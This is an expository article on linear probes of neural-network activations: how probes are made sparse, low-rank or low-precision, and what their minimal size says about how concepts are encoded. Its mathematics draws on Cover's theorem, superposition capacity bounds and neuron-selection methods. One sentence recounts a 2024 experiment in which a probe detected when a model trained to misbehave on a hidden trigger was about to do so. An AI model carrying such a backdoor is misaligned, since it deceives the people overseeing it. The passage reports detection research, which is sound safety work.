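# Small linear probes and what their size reveals about how a concept is encoded

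## What a linear probe is and how it can be made smaller

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from the internal state of a neural network. The concept can be anything a person can label, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a statement is true, or whether a word is a verb. As the network processes an input, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and the probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of them. Researchers use probes to find out which concepts a network represents and at which layer. An ordinary probe has a weight for every activation in the layer, but a much smaller probe often predicts the label nearly as well. Researchers have treated the smaller probe's size as evidence about how the network encodes the concept.

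### Where the activations come from

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token by itself. Both parts read from one running vector per token, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe what a feed-forward layer does to the residual stream h roughly like this:

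a = φ(W_in γ(h_old) + b_in)

h_new = h_old + W_out a + b_out

Here γ rescales the vector, W_in maps it to a new and usually much longer one, φ acts nonlinearly on each coordinate of that vector separately (pushing negative values towards zero), and W_out maps the result back to the residual stream's length. A probe can read either h or a. The word "neuron" can mean one coordinate of either vector, so it needs a qualifier, as in "feed-forward neuron" or "residual-stream neuron". Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for the coordinates of a.

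Their reason concerns the basis, the set of axes in which a vector is written. If someone rotated the whole residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read from it, the model would compute the same outputs, but every coordinate would have changed. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a basis non-privileged. In the feed-forward layer, φ acts on one coordinate at a time, so a rotation there would change the computation. That makes the basis privileged and concepts more likely to line up with single neurons, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Any count of neurons therefore depends on the choice of axes.

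### Fitting and testing a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name, for image classifiers. (Others were fitting similar classifiers to language representations at about the same time.) Their version handles many classes at once. With two classes it reduces to logistic regression:

p(y=1|h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

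The vector h holds the activations, w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, saves the activations, and looks for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability. The network stays frozen, so the probe's errors never change the network's weights. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. They also note that the fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

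Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, first rescales every activation to zero mean and unit variance, then penalises the sum of squared weights. This kind of penalty shrinks weights without setting them to zero, so the probe is still dense, meaning it can use every activation in the layer.

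A probe should be judged by its score on held-out data, examples not used to fit it. A dense probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and with fewer training examples than that it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. As an example of normal practice, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples up to 2,000 training and 500 test examples per class and removes test texts that also appear in training. If the researcher also chooses which activations to use, that choice must be based only on the training examples.

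A probe's held-out score measures how accessible a concept is to a weighted sum. Alain and Bengio put probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's categories. The probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input pixels to 31% at the last block. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked, so the later layers must have put the existing information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A smaller probe is a stricter test of how accessible the concept is.

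### Four restrictions

Alain and Bengio shrank some of their probes to save memory. The early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million activations each, and a single probe on all of them would have taken up gigabytes, so they used only a fixed random subset. Using size as a measurement is a slightly older idea. Alain and Bengio describe 2011 work by Montavon and colleagues, who compressed each layer of a small image network to its d leading components after a nonlinear transformation, fitted a linear classifier on those, and found that deeper layers needed a smaller d.

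The most direct way to make a probe smaller is to limit its number of non-zero weights. A k-sparse probe may use at most k activations. Finding the best k is hard because a layer of 4,096 activations has more than eight million pairs and about eleven billion triples, so practical methods mostly rank the activations by some score and refit a probe on the top k. Instead of neurons, a probe can use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few features out of a large dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* fits probes on 1, 20 and 100 SAE latents.

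A researcher can instead limit the probe's rank, the number of directions it uses. Each direction can combine all 4,096 neurons in the layer, so even a probe of very low rank may use every neuron. A dense probe for a yes-or-no concept already uses only one direction, w. Limiting the rank makes a difference when there are many classes, or when the researcher chooses a few directions in advance, such as the leading principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), and the probe learns only how to weight them. With 17 classes, a full probe on 4,096 activations has 69,649 parameters, while one that first projects the activations onto three learned directions has 12,356. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) found that the language model BERT relied on subspaces of as few as three dimensions for fine part-of-speech distinctions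 in subject–verb agreement. These subspaces appeared to be spread across many neurons.

The third option keeps all the weights but computes them from a formula. A difference-of-means probe sets w = μ₊ − μ₋, the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, which leaves only the constant to choose. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argued for this probe because, it said, logistic regression can settle on the wrong direction when the examples also vary in some unrelated feature. It reported that the formula was about as accurate as logistic regression on true and false statements. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained probe can separate the classes better when their averages are a poor guide to where they differ.

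Finally, a probe can be made smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. A standard weight takes 32 bits. A binary weight can only be −1 or +1 and takes one bit; a ternary weight can also be 0 and takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), which deals with whole language models, says that models trained from the start with ternary weights can match full-precision ones. This is only indirect support for coarse probes, because a network trained with ternary weights can adapt all its layers to them, whereas a probe cannot change the activations it receives.

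For a yes-or-no concept and a layer of 4,096 activations, with 32 bits per ordinary number and 12 bits to name one neuron out of 4,096, the restrictions leave the following:

| Probe | Non-zero weights | Numbers set by training | Bits to store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 4,096 | 4,097 | 131,104 |
| 16-sparse | 16 | 17, plus the choice of neurons | 736 |
| 1-sparse | 1 | 2, plus the choice of neuron | 76 |
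| Three fixed directions | up to 4,096 | 4 | 128, plus 393,216 for the directions |
| Difference of means | 4,096 | 1, plus two class averages | 131,104 |
| Ternary weights | up to 4,096 | 4,096 three-way choices and a constant | about 6,524 |
| Binary weights | 4,096 | 4,096 two-way choices and a constant | 4,128 |

"Small" can mean that a probe has few parameters to fit or that it takes little storage. The difference-of-means probe has almost nothing to optimise but takes as much storage as the dense probe. The probe on three directions has only four numbers to fit, but it is three times the size of the dense probe if the directions themselves are counted.

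### Scores, accuracy cost and minimal size

Accuracy, the share of examples a probe gets right, is misleadingly high for rare concepts. If 50 of 1,000 passages are in French, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. A probe that flags 40 of the 50 French passages and wrongly flags 20 others is 97% accurate, only two points higher. Its precision (the share of flagged passages that are French) is 40/60, or 0.67, and its recall (the share of French passages it flags) is 40/50, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. The probe that always answers "no" flags no French passages, so its F1 counts as zero.

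AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. It depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b has no effect. For a 1-sparse probe, the size of the weight doesn't matter either, only its sign and the choice of neuron. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore fits no classifier in its one-unit test and uses the strength of the unit's activation as the score. On a suite of 113 tasks, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.883 for single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and 0.925 for sets of sixteen.

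The accuracy cost of a restriction is the held-out score of the dense probe minus that of the restricted probe on the same data. It can be negative, since a dense probe with few training examples may overfit. The minimal size is the smallest number of neurons or directions whose probe scores within a stated tolerance of the unrestricted probe. The tolerance matters a good deal, as some invented scores show:

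| Neurons used (k) | Held-out accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 94.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 94.5 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| 256 | 95.8 | 0.2 |
| 4,096 (dense) | 96.0 | 0 |

The minimal size is 4 neurons with a tolerance of five points, 8 with two points, 64 with one point, and 256 with half a point. The same concept in the same layer could therefore be correctly reported as using "four neurons" or "hundreds of neurons". Noise is also a problem at the smallest tolerances, since an accuracy near 95% on 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference in accuracy between two probes tested on the same examples is less noisy than that, but a tolerance of half a point still requires a larger test set.

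### What the size might reveal

Researchers care about the minimal size of a probe because it is evidence about how a network stores a concept. In the simplest case, a local code, the network dedicates one neuron to the concept, and a 1-sparse probe should perform nearly as well as the dense one. In a distributed code, the concept's direction mixes several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues stress that distributed codes vary widely, from two to five neurons, through 10–20% of a layer, to the whole layer. If the code is spread over the whole layer, no probe limited to a small set of neurons should come close to the dense probe.

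Superposition, by contrast, concerns all of a network's features together. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but rarely, because they are seldom active together. Larger spaces can hold far more features like this, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models.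 It predicts neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

Probe size only partly distinguishes these accounts. In Pythia 1B, a small open language model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to many unrelated phrases but whose summed activation picks out "social security" almost perfectly. This looks like superposition, with a poor score at k = 1 and a good one at k = 3. But they also describe how a network might represent a living female soccer player with three dedicated neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer, which would produce the same pattern of scores.

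The central question about small probes is whether their success reflects the network, the axes used to describe its activations, the data, or the method that selected the neurons. There is evidence that each of the last three can matter. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a claim about linear encoding is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. In one of their examples, a 2023 study of a small model trained on records of Othello games, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when distinguishing black from white stones, but 99% when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone".

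The choice of examples can also make a neuron look more specific to a concept than it is. Gurnee and colleagues report a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. In ordinary text, however, titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which had been too rare among the negative examples to lower the score. A probe can also score well because the classes are far apart. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which a difference-of-means probe detected, with an AUROC above 99%, when a model trained to misbehave on a trigger was about to do so. The experimenters explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

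Selecting neurons by their training accuracy can favor one that did well by luck. If 4,096 neurons have nothing to do with a concept and each guesses at chance on 100 training examples, the best of them will still get about 68 right. On held-out data, that neuron's accuracy falls back to about 50%. Held-out data is less helpful for identifying which neurons matter when several carry the same signal, because a search for the sparsest probe may keep one and discard the others.

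## What the mathematics says probe size can measure

The two main measures of a probe's size are its rank, which is the number of directions it uses, and the number of neurons it uses. Rank doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but for a yes-or-no concept it is always one. The number of neurons can be anything from one to the width of the layer, and changing the axes can move it from one extreme to the other.

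### Rank

A yes-or-no probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the direction w, so two inputs whose activations differ only at right angles to w get the same score. The probe's rank is one whether the labels mark text as French or were assigned by coin toss.

With K classes, the probe has K weight vectors and predicts the class with the highest score w_k·h + b_k. Subtracting the same vector from all K weight vectors changes every score by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the logistic regression probabilities stay the same. Subtracting w_K from each makes the last vector zero, which leaves at most K − 1 directions.

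Rank is informative when a probe needs fewer directions than this ceiling. For instance, Lee and colleagues' survey lists studies of two older language models, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. Suppose the seven days sit at equal angles in a plane. A seven-class probe could use six directions, but two are enough: if each day's weight vector points at that day's position, the correct day always gets the highest score. We can infer from this that the days share a plane. A probe for "is it Tuesday?" needs only one direction, because a straight line can separate one corner of a heptagon from the rest, so its rank would not reveal the circle.

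### Rotating the axes

Any dense yes-or-no probe becomes a one-coordinate probe in suitable axes. Let u = w/‖w‖ be the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and choose a rotation matrix Q whose first row is u. In the new axes the activations are h′ = Qh, and their first coordinate is u·h, so

w·h + b = ‖w‖ h′₁ + b

Rotating the activations and the probe together can reduce a probe's non-zero weights from 4,096 to one without changing its prediction on any input. A rotation can also spread a concept from a single neuron evenly over 4,096 coordinates, with a weight of 1/64 on each for a direction of length one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features on two neurons. After a 45° rotation, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular and rotating back recovers everything.

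The claim that a concept has a one-neuron probe is therefore about both the concept and the basis. It is trivial if someone chose the axes to suit the concept, but it can be interesting if the axes were fixed without reference to the labels, and more so if the same axes work for many concepts. A rotation preserves angles, so it can't align two probe directions that are 60° apart with two different axes. If one fixed basis gave accurate one-coordinate probes for a hundred unrelated concepts, the choice of axes alone would be a poor explanation.

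Whether a network's own coordinates are a sensible basis depends on the part of the network. In the residual stream, a rotation Q leaves the outputs unchanged if W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ, W_out becomes Q W_out and the attention weights change to match. If the rescaling γ only divides by the vector's length, no further adjustment is needed, but other versions require another change to the weights. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see no reason other than quirks of optimisation to expect sparse probes there.

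The same trick fails in the feed-forward layer because rotating a vector before applying the nonlinearity φ can give a different result from rotating it afterward. For example, if φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45° rotation then gives about (0.71, 0.71). If we rotate first, (1, −1) becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change.

Some changes to a feed-forward layer leave the network's output the same. One can reorder its neurons or, with ReLU, double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights. Neither changes how many neurons a probe needs, so that number is a well-defined property of the network, unlike the number of residual-stream coordinates a probe needs. But neurons needn't match concepts one to one. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work on simplified models that had enough neurons to give each feature its own.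 Random initial weights sometimes assigned several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty favouring sparse activations then kept them there.

### One strong neuron or nine hundred weak ones

If the axes are meaningful, a simple model lets us calculate exactly how accuracy should change as a probe gets more neurons. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and neuron i averages +δ_i/2 on positive examples and −δ_i/2 on negative ones. Each neuron also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one, so δ_i is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations of the noise.

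For a probe restricted to a set S of neurons, the log-odds in favour of the positive class are Σ_{i∈S} δ_i a_i, where a_i is neuron i's activation. The best weights are therefore the mean differences themselves, so no probe can beat the difference-of-means probe here. Its score averages +D²/2 on positive examples and −D²/2 on negative ones, where D² = Σ_{i∈S} δ_i², and has a standard deviation of D. It makes a mistake only when noise pushes the score across zero, so

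best accuracy on S = Φ(D/2) = Φ(√(Σ_{i∈S} δ_i²) / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Consider three layers of 900 neurons. One has a single neuron with δ = 3 and nothing else of use. Another has δ = 0.1 on every neuron. A mixed layer has one neuron with δ = 2 and 500 with δ = 0.1. The squares add up to 9 in all three, so the dense probe always scores Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. The best k-sparse probes score as follows:

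| Neurons used (k) | One strong neuron (%) | 900 weak neurons (%) | Mixed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93.3 | 52.0 | 84.1 |
| 25 | 93.3 | 59.9 | 84.8 |
| 100 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 86.8 |
| 400 | 93.3 | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 900 (dense) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

With a tolerance of two points, the minimal sizes are 1, 741 and 342. The whole curve is more informative than the minimal size. In the mixed layer, for example, one neuron provides most of the probe's performance and hundreds of others add the last few points, which the figure of 342 doesn't show.

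The layer with one strong neuron and the layer with 900 weak ones are the same cloud of points in different axes. A rotation can turn one neuron with δ = 3 into 900 neurons with δ = 0.1 each, and the noise is the same in every direction. The dense score is therefore the same for both layers. The sparse scores differ, but this difference matters only if the choice of axes matters.

All these figures assume that the class averages are known exactly. With 400 training examples, 200 per class, each estimated δ_i has a standard error of 0.1, which is as large as the true value in the weak neurons. A dense difference-of-means probe is then only about 86% accurate in either layer. A probe restricted to the one strong neuron is still about 93% accurate, roughly seven points higher.

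### When the smallest probe misleads

The formula also assumes that each neuron's noise is independent. When it isn't, minimal size can be very misleading. Suppose fifty neurons hold exact copies of one signal, noise included, each with δ = 3. A probe on any one of them reaches 93.3% accuracy, and adding the other forty-nine doesn't improve it because they all have the same noise. The minimal size is therefore one, even though fifty neurons carry the concept.

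Partly shared noise has a milder effect of the same kind. If every neuron has the same δ and the noise in each pair of neurons has correlation ρ, then for k neurons kδ²/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) replaces the sum of squares. With δ = 1, a probe on a single neuron is 69.1% accurate. If the noise is independent, a probe on ten neurons reaches 94.3%, and one on a hundred makes almost no mistakes. With a correlation of just 0.1, ten neurons give 87.4%, a hundred give 93.5%, and accuracy cannot exceed 94.3% however many are added. An accuracy curve can therefore flatten while many relevant neurons remain to be added.

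Shared noise can also make the minimal size too large. Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the class, let n be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one, and take two neurons

A = y + n

B = n

A probe on A alone has an accuracy of Φ(1), or 84.1%. B has the same distribution in both classes, so a probe on B alone gets 50%. But A − B equals y exactly, so a probe with weights +1 and −1 is always right. The minimal size is therefore two at any tolerance below about 16 points, although only A carries the concept. A selection method that scores neurons one at a time would rank B last.

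Neuroscientists ran into this problem with linear classifiers fitted to brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) begins with essentially the same example, in which one channel records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights. According to the paper, one can infer from the two non-zero weights only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

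In their next example, a channel that is useless on its own gets the larger weight. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1's average differs between the classes. The noise has variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. When noise is correlated, the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix and δ is the vector of mean differences. Here their ratio is 1 : 2. The accuracy, Φ(√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)/2), is 93.1% with channel 1 alone and 99.0% with both.

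Haufe and colleagues call w an extraction filter and distinguish it from an activation pattern, which records how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. For a single probe with output ŝ = w·x, where x is the vector of recordings, the pattern is

a = Σ_x w / Var(ŝ)

Here Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the recordings, including the differences between classes. Up to scale, the pattern a is the covariance of each channel with the probe's output, and it corrects the count in both examples. In the example with A and B, the output is y, which has covariance 1 with A and 0 with B, so the pattern is (1, 0). With the fifty copies, the pattern is equally large on all fifty even if the probe uses only one.

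For the best linear classifier in these examples, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which a difference-of-means probe uses as its weights. Those weights show where the concept appears, whereas logistic regression fits weights to read the concept as accurately as possible. Given A and B, a difference-of-means probe gives B no weight, so its accuracy stays at 84.1%.

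Making the filter sparse doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in 100 datasets, with a distractor much stronger than the signal, and compared the estimated weights with the signal's true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for a classifier without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. Patterns computed from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. All the classifiers put sizeable weight on a region that had no signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that, in general, a filter may be sparse even when the signal it extracts is present in many channels, or dense even when that signal is present in only one.

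A probe that extracts the signal badly gives a bad pattern, and a pattern also picks up neurons that track something merely correlated with the concept. A pattern is a better guide than w to where the concept can be found, but it doesn't show which neurons the network uses.

### How many labellings a probe can fit

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 says exactly when a dense probe can fit arbitrary labels. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide the points into two classes. The number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

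C(p, N) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (p−1 choose i)

The proof adds points one at a time. If some hyperplane that produces a given labelling of the old points also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly one way or the other puts the new point in either class, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the labelling extends in only one way. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(p, N − 1). Hence C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and the formula follows from C(1, N) = 2. Cover and Efron credit the underlying geometry to Steiner, who treated two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

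A probe's constant b lets the hyperplane move off the origin, which counts as one more dimension. For the four corners of a square, N is therefore 3, and a probe can separate C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two give each pair of opposite corners its own class.

For 4,000 examples in a layer of 4,096 activations, the sum includes every binomial coefficient from (3999 choose 0) to (3999 choose 3999). These add up to 2^3999, and doubling gives 2^4000, the total number of labellings. So if the activations are in general position, a dense probe can classify all 4,000 training examples perfectly even when the labels are random, and a perfect training score is no evidence that the network represents anything. A dense probe can still fit nearly all labellings until the number of examples gets close to twice the number of dimensions, where the fraction it can fit drops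 abruptly. On 4,096 activations, a probe without a constant term can fit about 98% of labellings of 8,000 examples, exactly half of those of 8,192 examples, and about 1% of those of 8,400.

Real activations sometimes violate the assumption. For example, if a model reads from left to right, two texts that open with the same words have identical activations on those words, so no probe can use those activations to give the texts different labels.

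A sparse probe can fit far fewer labellings. There are about 2^148 ways to choose 16 of 4,096 neurons, and each choice allows at most about 2^148 labellings, so all 16-sparse probes together can separate at most about 2^296 of the 2^4000 possible labellings. If one of them perfectly separates 4,000 examples, the labels are almost certainly related to the activations. The theorem covers only perfect separation, so held-out data is still needed to rule out partial fits that arise by chance.

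### How many concepts a layer can keep readable

So far there has been one concept per layer. A layer in superposition holds many, and they interfere with one another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read all of them. They assume that the activations are an exact weighted sum

h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m

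where z_j is the value of feature j and a_j is its representation vector. Each feature has a probe vector b_i, and the probe's output is

b_i·h = z_i (b_i·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (b_i·a_j)

The second term is interference from the other features. The output must come within ε of z_i for every feature and every input on which at most s features are active, with values between −1 and 1. (The paper writes k for this number, but here k counts neurons in a probe.)

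They prove that a width of order s² log m is enough for a fixed ε, and that a width of order (s²/log s) log(m/s) is necessary for any choice of vectors. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, need a width of only order s log(m/s) if the decoder can be non-linear. The number of features, m, enters only through a logarithm, so a layer can hold exponentially more readable features than it has neurons. The required width grows much faster with s, the number of features active at once. In the worst case the s overlaps all have the same sign and add up, so each has to be smaller than about ε/s. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by up to roughly √(log m / d), so d must grow with s² to keep the overlaps that small.

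Instead of the worst case, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one given set of s active features and draws all the directions at random. The overlaps then have random signs and mostly cancel, so a width of order s log m makes an error larger than ε unlikely. To show how much this matters, the table uses the explicit constants in the two proofs to give widths that suffice for an error below one half, which is enough to tell a present feature from an absent one. The last column allows a 1% chance of failure and assumes no noise beyond the interference.

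| Features (m) | Active at once (s) | Every combination | One given combination, 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,200 | 2,080 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |

Garg and colleagues' construction requires only 50% more neurons to represent a thousand times as many features, but four times as many neurons when twice as many features are active at once.

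Vompa argues that networks typically operate in the less demanding regime. But the proof assumes that directions are independent and uniformly random, that feature values don't depend on those directions, and that any further noise is small, shrinking as 1/√(log m). The simulations that checked the bound, with 40,000 trials per setting, also used random directions. In a trained network the directions are fixed, and features that often occur together may overlap by more than chance. The quadratic bound, in contrast, may be too strict, since a network could tolerate errors on combinations of features that hardly ever occur. Shi and colleagues similarly note that average accuracy on a realistic mix of inputs can behave differently from a guarantee that covers every input.

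The most relevant result for probes is the version for yes-or-no features. Garg and colleagues require only that a threshold on the output separate inputs with the feature from inputs without it, rather than that the output be close to z_i. The same lower bound holds if s is less than √m, even when each probe includes an added constant and an increasing activation function such as the sigmoid.

These bounds apply to the width of the layer, not to the number of neurons in a probe. In the construction behind the upper bound, every entry of every a_i is +1/√d or −1/√d, so every active feature affects every neuron with equal strength. A single neuron is therefore a poor guide to any of the million features, though a dense probe can read any of them. A local code in the same layer could hold only d features, so a network with far more concepts than neurons can benefit from a code like this one,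 even though small probes do badly on it.

The paper also shows that a probe's weights need not match the direction in which a network stores a concept. Reading feature i requires b_i to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but b_i doesn't have to be close to feature i's own representation vector, a_i. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which every feature is readable even though each b_i is almost perpendicular to its a_i and all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction. This is the distinction between filters and patterns again. Such examples require long vectors, because b_i and a_i must nearly coincide if all the vectors have length at most one and the error is small.

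A concept can also be present without being linearly readable. Shi and colleagues consider two rare yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, stored in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that applies ReLU to h and −h recovers both features except when they are active together. The best linear prediction of either feature's value explains only half its variance, however rare the features are. A probe has an easier task because it only has to answer yes or no. Checking whether h exceeds ½ detects f₁ except when both features are active. Detecting whether exactly one feature is active is harder, because h is 1 or −1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no, so no single threshold separates the two answers. A decoder that takes the absolute value of h is always correct.

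## How a few neurons are chosen

A k-sparse probe is only as good as the neurons it uses, and there are far too many sets of neurons to try them all. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, write the choice as an optimisation problem:

S* = argmax_{|S| ≤ k} Σ_n log p(y_n | h_{n,S}; θ_S)

Here S is a set of at most k neurons, h_{n,S} contains example n's activations on those neurons, y_n is the example's label, and θ_S is the weights of a probe fitted to those neurons alone. The sum runs over examples held out from the fitting. Because these examples influence the choice of neurons, the final score has to come from a third set of examples.

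BERT's residual stream has 768 neurons, and there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose 10 of them. If fitting and scoring each probe took a millisecond, trying every set would take about 600 billion years. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always finds it.

Greedy forward selection, the obvious compromise, fits 768 one-neuron probes and keeps the best neuron, then fits the 767 two-neuron probes that include it, and so on. Choosing ten neurons takes 768 + 767 + … + 759 = 7,635 fits, and choosing fifty takes 37,175. That is feasible for one concept and a fast probe, but not for a hundred concepts in every layer of a large model. Greedy search also never removes a neuron it has chosen. It would find the noise-cancelling pair A and B, because A is the best first choice and B then helps most. But if A's noise were ten times larger, A alone would be right only 54%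 of the time, and any slightly better neuron would be chosen first instead.

### Scoring each neuron separately

The methods that need the least compute score each neuron separately, keep the k neurons with the highest scores, and fit a new probe to those neurons. The simplest score is the mean difference, which is the size of the neuron's weight in a difference-of-means probe.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extends this to concepts with several labels, such as grammatical case, by adding up the absolute differences over every pair of labels. The calculation takes one pass through the data and no fitting. Its main weakness is that it depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. A noisy neuron with class averages of 40 and 50 outranks a neuron that is always 1 on positive examples and 0 on negative ones. The F-statistic,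 which Gurnee and colleagues also tried, corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them.

Mutual information is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that a neuron's activation removes:

I(y; a_j) = H(y) − H(y | a_j)

where H is entropy. Units don't affect it, and it detects any kind of relationship, including kinds that a linear probe can't use. Suppose a neuron averages zero in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Large activations of either sign then point to the second class, so the mutual information is well above zero. Logistic regression would still give the neuron a weight of zero, because the averages are equal. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour approximation that took about a hundred times as long as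 the mean difference.

All these scores rate each neuron separately from the others in the set, so a neuron like B scores zero, while copies of a good neuron all score highly. For example, if we add fifty neurons with δ = 1 and independent noise to the earlier fifty copies of a neuron with δ = 3 (a gap of three standard deviations between the class averages), the ten neurons with the largest mean difference are all copies, and a probe on them is only 93.3% accurate. A probe on the best ten, which are one copy and nine of the weaker neurons, is 98.3% accurate.

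### Ranking by a dense probe's weights

Fitting a dense probe adjusts all the weights together, so each weight depends on what the other neurons contribute. The usual objective is to minimise

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + λ₁ Σ_j |w_j| + λ₂ Σ_j w_j²

where each label y_i is +1 or −1. The researcher ranks neurons by |w_j|, keeps the top k and refits. Using only the λ₁ term is called L1 regularisation, and using both penalties is called an elastic net. The L1 term charges the same price for every unit of weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would lower the prediction loss faster than λ₁ per unit. The squared term has no such effect, because it costs almost nothing near zero.

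Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons this way in 2019, under the name "linguistic correlation analysis". When there are several labels, each neuron has one weight per label, and their algorithm took the same number of neurons for each label. Antverg and Belinkov point out that if ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the top ten will include five for each label, and three of the second label's five will be useless. They instead rank each neuron by its average absolute weight across the labels, and report that this worked better in early experiments.

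Weights also depend on units, but in the opposite direction from mean differences, because a neuron with large activations needs only a small weight. Rescaling the activations solves that problem, but correlated neurons are harder to handle. In the example with fifty copies, the best total weight on the copies is 3, and each weaker neuron gets 1. Even a slight squared penalty divides the 3 equally, leaving 0.06 per copy. The top ten are then all weaker neurons, and accuracy is 94.3%. Under a pure L1 penalty, every way of dividing the weight among the copies gives the same penalty, so the ranking depends on details of the solver and can change from sample to sample. For reasons like these, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that choosing neurons by the probe's performance would be more robust than choosing by weight.

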